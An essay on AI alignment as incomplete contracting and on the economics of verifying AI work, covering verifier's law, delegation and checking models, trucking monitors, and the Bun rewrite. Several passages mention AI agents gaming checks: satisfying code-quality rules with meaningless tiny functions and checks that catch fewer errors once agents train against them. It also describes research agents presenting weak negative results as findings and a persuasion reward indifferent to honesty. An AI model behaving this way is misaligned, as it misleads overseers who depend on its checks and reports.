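"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of multitask incentives to AI. A request to fetch coffee sounds like one task, but it also requires not hurting anyone in the break room. For a self-driving car, arriving quickly is easier to reward than letting other drivers merge, so the designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed or leave it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later showed in their model that a designer can also keep gaining value by revising the objective at regular intervals, which corresponds to renegotiating a contract.

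Contracts between people work despite their gaps because both sides assume terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot given only the reward for carrying boxes would knock the vase over.

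*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends this argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible request. Language models have an advantage over the robot because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes most of the unwritten terms. In Wang and Huang's model, this knowledge would affect unscored work through the term (1 − λ)w. An AI agent that repairs a payments service can explain why the next engineer will want readable code. But the worker in the example has a further reason to respect the vase, because she would suffer if she broke it. Hadfield and Koh therefore ask what legal institutions might give AI agents incentives to behave well, and treat the question as open.

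## Judging which tasks a machine can learn: written rules, examples and checkable results

A company that can't retrain a model still decides which tasks to give it, so it needs to predict which tasks a machine can do well. The usual basis for that prediction has changed twice. Programmers once had to write down the rules for a task. Later they could instead supply examples of the task done well, and more recently they have let models practise on tasks whose results a program can check.

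### Written rules

In 1966, the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motor car. Such skills are hard to program because a programmer has to give the computer explicit instructions. The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in 2014, a decade after using it to explain how computers were changing work.

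Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not the task is dull or frequent. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003 because nobody could write down rules for it, even though most adults do it without much thought. Weaving a complicated portrait in silk has been routine since the Jacquard loom of 1801, which read its instructions from punched cards, more than 10,000 of them in one surviving program.

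In their model, an economy's output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and non-routine work that people do, C is the work computers do, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Computers replace people one for one in routine tasks, but routine and non-routine work make each other more productive. For example, a quick search of past cases can improve a lawyer's argument.

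A unit of routine work can't earn more than ρ, the price of having a computer do it. Suppose β is ½ and ρ falls from ½ to ¼. Firms then use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work. The wage for a unit of routine work, such as bookkeeping, halves from ½ to ¼, while the wage for a unit of non-routine work, such as managing, doubles from ½ to 1.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined American employment data with the Labor Department's descriptions of each occupation. They ranked jobs by each kind of task, on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 6.8 points for non-routine analytic tasks and by 11.5 for non-routine interactive ones, such as managing people. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and by 4.3 for routine manual ones. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s. The later shifts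 were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

The researchers estimate, in a calculation they call illustrative, that these changes could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that share came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. In 1976, for example, a government handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

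The model has a good record for the decades it covers, but its examples of work that computers couldn't take over have held up less well. Autor and colleagues said computers would help people with hypothesis testing, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion and managing others, and would barely affect truck driving and janitorial work. They also said that programmable rules couldn't handle city driving or reading the handwriting on a cheque.

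Machines now read handwriting, and driverless taxis carry passengers through several cities. AI systems beat champion debaters in written debates. Language models can suggest a diagnosis or draft a contract, though a doctor or lawyer is usually still responsible for the result. Managing people and cleaning buildings remain mostly human work.

Autor and colleagues wrote that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they mentioned in a footnote that neural networks and other pattern-recognition software were under development. They were right that rules couldn't capture these tasks, but machines turned out to be able to do them without rules.

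### Examples in place of rules

A payments company can easily write a rule that refuses expired cards, but not one that recognizes every fraudulent payment, because experienced investigators often can't say exactly why a payment looks suspicious. But the company has records of millions of past payments and knows which ones the cardholders later disputed. A training procedure can produce a program that nobody could have written by hand, by adjusting a model until its predictions match those records.

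Whether learning from examples gets around Polanyi's paradox depends on how many examples there are. If the company has ten million past payments and one in a thousand was fraudulent, the model has 10,000 frauds to learn from. That is plenty for the common tricks, but a rare one may appear only two or three times. Accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud. Autor's 2014 essay, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, reports a similar worry among researchers that machine learning would do well on average but miss the important exceptions.

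Language models extended learning from examples to almost anything people write down, which helps explain why machines became able to do so many of the tasks on the 2003 list at about the same time. But a model trained to predict existing code learns the shortcuts of hurried engineers along with the habits of careful ones. Imitation alone doesn't steer it toward the better code, and is unlikely to lead it to a method that none of the engineers used.

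### Practice against a check

A model can learn from its own attempts when their results can be checked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts at problems such as mathematics questions with an answer key or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its working before it answers, and each attempt earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with a positive difference more probable and those with a negative difference less probable.

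When nine of sixty-four attempted repairs pass the tests, the average reward is 0.14. Subtracting that average from each reward gives +0.86 for a success and −0.14 for a failure. If all sixty-four pass, or none do, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

This is also why a model that learns by practice still needs examples. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will succeed. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Training on human work must first make the model good enough to succeed sometimes by luck.

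The program checks only the answer, so no person has to demonstrate or grade the steps. According to Karpathy's review of 2025, models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how. He concluded that how far an AI system can practise a task is the best predictor of whether the task will be automated. zby points out that a system can also improve its work by retrying during use, without further training.

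### Verifier's law

Wei made a similar claim in 2025 and called it verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
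- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, can be checked in a moment even if it took a while to solve. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

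Checking takes less effort when someone has done part of the work in advance. Reading unfamiliar code for mistakes is slow, but a good set of tests makes it quick to check any number of attempts at the same program. An easy check may be incomplete, though. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which a team of engineers took years to build but a layperson can quickly see is working. She can't tell from visiting the site whether it stores passwords safely or whether the next engineer will understand its code.

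Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. He also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because a record with hardly any tasks that are difficult to check can't show that such tasks are harder to learn.

The law can also mislead a company that judges whether a model can learn a task by whether the company itself could check the work. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that merely resemble ones with known answers. A model can practise on mathematics problems from old competitions, whose answers the developers have, and then tackle a new one whose answer nobody has. Learning depends on whether the developer could check the answers to the practice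 problems. The company that uses the model may have no way to check the result, which makes the work riskier to delegate but not necessarily harder for the model to do.

### From routine to measurable

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, draw the broadest conclusion from this change. They claim that whether machines will take over a task now depends on whether it can be measured, rather than on whether it is routine. On this view, prestige and years of training don't protect work from automation if someone can score the result. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, adds that the task must have a feedback loop, so that the score can be used to improve the next attempt.

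Catalini and his co-authors start from this claim in modeling what it costs to automate and check work, whereas Autor and colleagues tested their own claim on four decades of employment data. Catalini's group also expects AI to keep turning unmeasured things into data, so a job that is safe from automation today may not stay safe.

"No longer" overstates the change. An ordinary program can follow most of the payments team's checklist for retiring a secret key without any practice, even though nobody can readily verify the result. Automatic checks increase the number of tasks that machines can learn, but written rules still suffice where people can write them, and examples still suffice for many other tasks.

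### Mathematics and open-ended research

If checkable results matter this much, AI should do much better on hard problems that have definite answers than on those that don't. Its most striking results on the first kind are in mathematics. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4 is its hardest part.

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The test changed between the two scores, but that can't account for much of the gap.

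This is the kind of success Wei predicted, though we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from practice against checks. Even in mathematics, a check's reliability depends on the people who prepared it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on work without a definite answer. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access to write its own paper on each question. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

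The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

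Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The models were also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the contrast with FrontierMath partly reflects a difference in models. A comparison within AI research is more informative. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI agents beat expert human performance at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. Agents of roughly the same generation did well when the research goal was to improve a score and badly when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

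A missing check only partly explains the failure, because the agents had a usable signal that their work wasn't good enough. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept the same design instead of starting again.

Models may never have had much chance to learn how to do research. A model can attempt a repair thousands of times a day, but a research project takes days, and an expert then needs more time to judge it. Research can be measured, as the authors' score of 2 out of 6 shows, but not at the speed and scale that Wei's law requires.

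Expert judgment is also often noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is one reason to discount the occasional AI-written paper that gets through peer review. For example, one of three manuscripts from Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Another reason is that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes.

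### Persuasion

Nobody can write down rules for a good argument, and Autor and colleagues classed persuasion as a human task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against unusually persuasive people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again.

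The human side included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

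The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This improved their results by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI normally answered almost at once with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When it had to match their length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, although equalling elite debaters without that advantage is still impressive.

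In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

Persuasion can't be reduced to written rules, but these experiments could measure its outcome as a change in a rating or a sum of money. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that machines need written rules, but not to Catalini and colleagues' claim about measurable work. It fits Wei's law less well, because a conversation lasted about 14 minutes and any one person's change of mind is a very noisy measure of the argument's quality. Even with roughly a thousand conversations for the debaters, the estimate of 4.6 points had a margin of error of 1.5 points.

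The AI systems also didn't have to practise against this measure during the experiment. They included general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which were instructed to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Measurement helped people choose the strategy, but the models presumably got most of their skill from training on other things. A company that assumes AI can't do a task because nobody could have trained it on that exact task may be badly wrong.

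The same experiments make it easier to imagine training a model directly on persuasion. A charity that holds millions of conversations could average out the noise and reward a model for every pound it raises. An honest appeal and a misleading one would earn the same reward if they raised the same amount.

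## Comparing the cost of checking with the gain from delegating

AI can do some tasks well even though the results are hard to check. A company with such a task can give it to a person, let an AI agent do it unchecked, or pay to have the agent's work checked. The best choice depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors the check catches, and how much harm the remaining errors do.

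### A break-even calculation

Suppose a correct repair is worth 100 to the payments company. An engineer costs 40 and always repairs correctly. An AI agent costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. A check costs 10 and catches 80% of the agent's errors, and the engineer then redoes those repairs. An undetected wrong repair is worth nothing and causes 200 in damage.

- The engineer's work is worth 100 − 40 = 60.
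- Unchecked AI work is worth 0.9 × 100 − 1 − 0.1 × 200 = 69.
- With the check, 98% of repairs end up correct, 8% need the engineer and 2% are missed errors. The work is worth 0.98 × 100 − 1 − 10 − 0.08 × 40 − 0.02 × 200 = 79.8.

The ranking changes with the damage from a missed error:

| Damage from a missed error | Engineer | Unchecked AI | Checked AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 84 | 82.8 |
| 200 | 60 | 69 | 79.8 |
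| 1,000 | 60 | −11 | 63.8 |
| 2,000 | 60 | −111 | 43.8 |

Unchecked AI work is best if the damage is below 65, checked AI work is best if it is between 65 and 1,190, and using the engineer is best if it is above 1,190.

To find the most a check can cost, let V be the value of a correct repair, L the damage from a missed error, h the engineer's cost and a the AI agent's. The agent is wrong with probability u, and the check catches a share q of its errors. A check that costs k improves on unchecked AI work if

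k < uq(V + L − h)

and checked AI work is better than the engineer's if

k < h(1 − uq) − a − u(1 − q)(V + L)

When a missed error does 1,000 of damage, these limits are 84.8 and 13.8. A check that costs 50 would prevent more damage than it costs, but the company would still do better to give the repair to the engineer, because delegating with checks pays only if a check costs less than 13.8.

A more thorough check can be worth a higher price. A check that caught 95% of errors would raise the limit from 13.8 to 29.7, so paying 20 for it would be better than paying 10 for the original one.

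A more accurate AI agent makes checks less valuable. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the original check is worth only 8.48 even when a missed error does 1,000 of damage, so the company should stop paying 10 for it. But the company still needs some checks to know how accurate the agent is and to notice if an update makes it worse.

The company may also be able to check only some repairs. Suppose the agent gets 18% of difficult repairs wrong and 2% of easy ones, and half of the repairs are difficult. With damage of 200, checking only the difficult repairs is worth 82.7 on average, compared with 79.8 for checking everything. This works only if the company can tell in advance which repairs are difficult.

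The example assumes that the check never rejects a correct repair, which overstates the value of delegating. If the check rejects 10% of correct repairs and the engineer redoes them unnecessarily, the value of checked work at damage of 1,000 falls from 63.8 to 60.2. The example also assumes that the engineer never makes mistakes, and a company that assumes this will delegate too little. If she gets 5% of repairs wrong, her own work is worth only 5, while checked AI work is still worth 59.4.

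### When the worker decides whether to check

In many companies, the engineer who uses the AI agent decides how carefully to check its work, and a failure harms her less than it harms her employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model her decision in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. She chooses how much work to delegate and how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into checking it. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes any task in which she finds an error.

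In the illustrative example, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the company, while a failure costs the worker 6 and the company 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The company bears the equivalent of 30% of the worker's effort costs. Using the AI costs her nothing, and checking at full effort costs her 1.

Suppose two workers differ only in how well they check, and doing the task herself would cost either one 2.5. At full effort, the good checker finds 67% of the AI's errors and the poor checker finds 23%.

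| What the worker does | Good checker's payoff | Company's payoff | Poor checker's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 2.00 | 6.75 | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.10 | 4.90 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks at full effort | 3.97 | 8.98 | 2.75 | 6.11 |

The poor checker does best for herself by delegating everything and checking nothing, although the company would rather she did the task herself. The good checker also delegates, but the level of checking effort that is best for her is about 0.68, which gives her 4.03 and the company 8.48. The company gains from giving her the AI, but it would gain more if she checked harder. Neither worker is lazy or mistaken about how good the AI is.

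Small changes can make a worker switch between delegating none of her work and all of it, because her payoff changes in proportion to the share she delegates. For example, a poor checker who can do the task herself at a cost of 1.3 gets 3.20 by doing it and 3.10 by delegating, so she does it herself. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 66%, her payoff from delegating rises to 3.24 and she delegates everything. The slight improvement in the AI therefore lowers the company's payoff from 7.11 to 5.16.

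The company could penalize failures more heavily, but Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can help over one range and hurt over another. Training the worker to find errors may not solve the problem either, because being better at checking makes delegation newly attractive to some workers.

The numbers in this model are illustrative, and real workers probably switch less abruptly. For example, an engineer might keep doing the repairs she enjoys. But the conflict of interest requires only that she does the work of checking while the company bears most of the damage.

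### Cost to automate and cost to verify

A company and its customers can have the same conflict. Suppose a missed error does 1,000 of damage, of which the company bears only 50 and its customers bear the rest in overdraft fees and hours on the phone. Unchecked AI work is worth 84 to the company and checked work is worth 82.8, so the company skips the check. But unchecked work is worth −11 once the customers' losses are included.

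Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate, with i running from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. In the simplest version of their model, the cost to automate a task is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify the result is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the wage, S is the checker's experience, and t(i) is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for some programming mistakes and years for an investment in a new company. A long wait raises the cost of checking even if the inspection is short, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until then. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

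Companies automate a task when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it when c_H is below B, the most they will pay for the check. If w is 40, S is 4 and B is 20, they can afford to verify work whose outcome becomes clear within two units of time, say two days. Doubling K doubles the share of tasks worth automating, up to 100%, but does not change the two-day limit.

The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The examples from the payments company are only illustrations:

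| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: repairs that good tests cover | Runaway Risk Zone: reorganizing code whose flaws may take years to appear |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: replacing a broken card reader in a shop | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding which country to expand into |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. It can understate the problem. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify and 30 are both. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but 30 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone because they are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the tasks in that zone as the source of the risk. The gap equals the share of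 tasks in the zone when every task is cheap to automate.

They measure the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share of it that people verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intentions. If L is 100, s is 0.6 and τ is 0.9, X is 4. If the agents' work then doubles while people verify the same amount as before, s falls to 0.3 and X rises to 14. The harm more than triples although the agents are no worse. Catalini and colleagues call X a "Trojan Horse" externality, an externality being a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The work looks valuable when it arrives, and its defects appear later.

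A company in this model chooses its verification budget to minimize the cost of checks plus ℓX, where X is the amount of harm and ℓ is the price the company pays for each unit of it. If courts, insurers and customers penalize failures only lightly, ℓ is close to zero and the company has almost no reason to check. Competition makes this worse when buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, because unchecked work is cheaper. Each company also has reason to wait for others to develop better checking methods and then copy them. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would raise ℓ.

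Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and do not estimate how many tasks fall into each zone, how fast the gap is growing or how much harm unchecked work does. They observe that the first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. This fits the theory, but these products may have come first because early models were best at those tasks.

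### Whether human time limits verification

The gap widens in the model because computing power grows while human time does not. This is partly a matter of definition, because when Catalini and colleagues discuss production, they count automated checks, such as software tests, as execution rather than verification. Verification then includes only checks that still need human judgment, so human time necessarily limits it. The useful question is how much verification will remain after companies have automated all the checks they can.

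*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) presents a theory of when companies assemble products from outside components. AI agents make such components easier to find and combine, but companies gain less from this if the results are expensive to verify. The paper predicts that this obstacle will weaken as evaluation technology improves, where verification is difficult only because nobody has invested in the tools. For example, a payments company with poor tests can write better ones. It can also use AI evaluators, which cost much less than experts but may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

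A cheap check is useful only if it keeps working when an AI agent learns to pass it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, cheap and hard to exploit exist today only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. In the break-even example with damage of 1,000, suppose training against the check cut the share of errors it catches from 80% to 40%. Checked AI work would then be worth 21.4, compared with 60 for the engineer's work, but a company that still assumed an 80% catch rate would keep delegating to the AI.

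Even running programs are only partly a formal domain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two gaps in software engineering: a requirement gap between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap between the real world and the simplified version that developers test against. A repair might pass every test but fail because a bank's real system responds more slowly than the test copy. To find this out, the company may need to run the repair on real payments for a month, which takes little of anyone's attention but can't be sped up with more computing power.

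Catalini and colleagues include this delay as t(i) in their formula for the cost of human checking. They leave it out of their formula for AI checking, so that cost falls towards zero as computing power grows, even for investments that take years to succeed or fail. They warn that the low cost would give false confidence because agents and checkers make similar mistakes. But even an AI checker that made entirely different mistakes would still have to wait for the outcome or predict it.

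Besides checking, people may also spend time deciding what the result should be. In the model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human effort on new work that is difficult to verify grows as (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the job, ν is the share that is new, and c is the human effort needed to check each unit. If E is 100 hours, ν is 0.2 and c is 0.3, people spend 50 hours. A perfect automatic check would save 30 of those hours, but people would still spend the other 20 deciding what the result should be.

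Human time therefore seems to limit verification in some cases but not in general. It matters most where people have not decided what they want. Elsewhere, the obstacle may be that the outcome takes a long time to appear, or that nobody has built a test yet.

### Cheaper measurement in trucking

New technology can make work easier to check, as it did in American trucking. In the late 1980s, firms began to install two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders stored a truck's speed, its sudden braking and the length of each stop, and managers read the data when the driver returned. Electronic vehicle management systems recorded the same things, and also showed dispatchers where a truck was and let them send messages to the driver on the road.

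*Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard, examines how the computers affected whether companies shipped goods in their own trucks or hired an outside carrier. Baker also developed the theory of distorted measures.

Some drivers unload, sort and store cargo as well as drive, which creates a multitask problem. A driver can take longer over the cargo and then speed between stops to make up the time, and arrival times alone won't reveal this. Firms can respond by putting less weight on punctuality or allowing more slack in the schedule, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise.

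The broader job also makes it harder to find the truck's next load. Managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but that a delivery with a lot of service had a window of two to three hours. Outside carriers profit from keeping their trucks full, so they tend to prefer drivers who just drive. A company that wants more service from drivers therefore has reason to own the trucks.

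Trip recorders showed how drivers divided their time, which made the broader job easier to manage, so Baker and Hubbard predicted that the recorders would lead more companies to use their own trucks. Vehicle management systems gave the same information, but they also helped dispatchers find the next load, which favoured outside carriers. In 1992, 8.8% of companies' own trucks had trip recorders, compared with 6.5% of outside carriers' trucks. For vehicle management systems, the figures were 5.8% and 15.4%.

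Baker and Hubbard tested the predictions with government surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, each covering about 19,000 to 32,000 tractor-trailers. They found that better monitoring of drivers moved work towards companies' own fleets, while better coordination moved it towards outside carriers. The surveys did not record drivers' duties, so the evidence that jobs became broader is indirect. Firms also chose which trucks to equip, and other changes they were planning may have influenced that choice.

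The computers also affected whether drivers owned their trucks. As with other contractors, ownership gives drivers a reason to look after the asset, but a firm needs that incentive less once it can see how they drive. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard found that driver ownership fell as on-board computers spread, particularly for long hauls. They also reported in the 2000 working paper version that drivers who didn't own their trucks drove better if the trucks had computers.

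In trucking, cheaper measurement apparently led some firms to give workers broader jobs instead of limiting them to the part that was already easy to measure. A company with a detailed log of its AI agent's actions might likewise trust the agent with more of the payments service. But a trip recorder could show how long a driver spent unloading, not how carefully he stacked the boxes. Similarly, a log of which files an agent changed won't show whether the next engineer can understand them.

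## Standardizing work so that its results can be checked

On-board computers made truck drivers' existing work easier to observe. A principal can also change the work itself so that its results are easier to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute deadline clauses in commercial construction to standardized work.

Suppose the payments company's support staff deal with customers who believe a shop has charged them twice. Customers explain the problem by email, and each employee investigates in her own way. The manager can count the disputes an employee closes, but to judge a decision she has to repeat the investigation. She could standardize the work in five steps:

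1. She splits the job into finding the two charges, deciding whether they are for the same purchase, issuing the refund and writing to the customer.
2. She fixes the inputs, so that customers fill in a form with the order number, date and amount.
3. She defines an acceptable result, such as a refund of exactly the duplicated amount within five working days.
4. She has the staff record what they do at each stage, which lets her trace a wrong refund to the decision that caused it.
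5. She automates one part at a time and compares the results with the staff's.

If she automated first, she would have no record of how well people did the same work. She may also find that she doesn't need an AI agent for much of it. Once the form supplies an order number, an ordinary program can search for two identical charges.

### From workshop to factory

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, promoted this approach in the decades around 1900. In his time studies he broke a job into small movements, timed them with a stopwatch, and used the times to set a standard method and a standard day's output. Managers could then compare any worker with the standard. But Taylor was a paid consultant to firms whose results he reported, so a government study from the same period is better evidence.

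In 1894, Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare hand and machine production. His staff recorded every step in making more than 600 goods, once by hand and once in a modern factory. Their Hand and Machine Labor study, published in 1899, was so detailed that statisticians of the time couldn't calculate summary figures from it.

*"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) compares how men's laced shoes were made by hand and in a factory. A shoemaker working by hand performed 72 tasks, while the factory divided production into 173. Selecting and sorting the leather was one task for the shoemaker and eight in the factory. Only 80 of the factory's tasks used steam power. Workers did many of the others with scissors or knives, or by eye alone.

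The factory also standardized its inputs. The shoemaker traced each customer's foot and carved a last, the wooden form around which he built the shoe. This took 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a specialist and used them for thousands of pairs.

Inspection could become a separate task too. In a factory that made garden rakes, six men carried out sixteen operations. For every dozen rakes, the last operation, inspecting the rakes and supervising the works, took one man 24 minutes, while cutting the iron took less than two and a half minutes.

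In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) compared 4,405 operations that the study had matched between the two methods. On average, the factory needed 17.2% of the labour time, almost a sixfold gain. Steam and water power accounted for only a quarter to a third of this gain. The finer division of labour and high-volume production together mattered about as much as power, although Atack and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as less exacting.

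Wright's staff chose the most modern factories they could find, and the records of hand production were on average about three decades older, so the sixfold gain probably overstates the typical one. The study also compares hand and machine production without recording how one turned into the other. Some firms may have divided the work first and mechanized the simpler tasks later, while others may have bought an engine and then reorganized the work around it.

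Engineers still use the same approach. They often simplify a machine's surroundings instead of making the machine more adaptable, as Autor notes in his 2014 essay on Polanyi's paradox. A robot can fit a windscreen on an assembly line because every car arrives in the same position. Replacing a cracked windscreen on a customer's driveway is much harder to automate.

### Splitting work until each part can be checked

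Tomašev and colleagues propose a version of this for AI agents, which they call contract-first decomposition. The principal delegates a task only if she can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, expensive or complex to check, she keeps splitting the task until the available methods, such as automated tests or formal proofs, can verify each part.

Before work begins, a contract sets out how the head of the payments team will verify the result, what happens if it fails, and how often the agent will report its progress. She can also assign some parts to people. This takes effort, so Tomašev and colleagues expect that tasks below some level of complexity are better done directly. For example, she would not write a contract for correcting one spelling mistake.

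Splitting a vague task into checkable parts works well for double billing. "Fix the billing service" is too vague to check, but an engineer can write a test for a part of it, such as "never charge the same order twice when the connection drops". Even if every part passes its test, the parts may not work together. If ten parts are each correct 99% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are correct only about 90% of the time, and combining them can introduce more errors.

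The procedure seems to work less well for keeping code understandable. The company could require short functions, a written description of each one, and no duplicated code. A program can check all three, but an AI agent could satisfy them with hundreds of tiny functions whose descriptions explain nothing. These requirements replace the company's goal with something easier to check. The company would do better to stop splitting the goal into smaller requirements and ask an engineer to read the code.

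Checks at delivery can also miss later obligations. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses contract-first decomposition in a proposal for evaluating AI agents that serve outside clients. The paper proposes following agents' work over time, because an agent that delivers working code may still have to maintain it and handle changing requirements.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Software developers often already have many of the necessary checks. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to do much of the memory management themselves. Memory management mistakes often caused small leaks and occasionally crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

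In May 2026, Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

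Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, one of the languages Bun's users write in, so the tests didn't depend on whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust and could also check the translation. On Linux, the 60,624 tests contained almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner also standardized the work before delegating it. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, and had it compile a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Two copies reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and he told them to assume the code was wrong.

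According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making it compile and pass the tests. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through in batches. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

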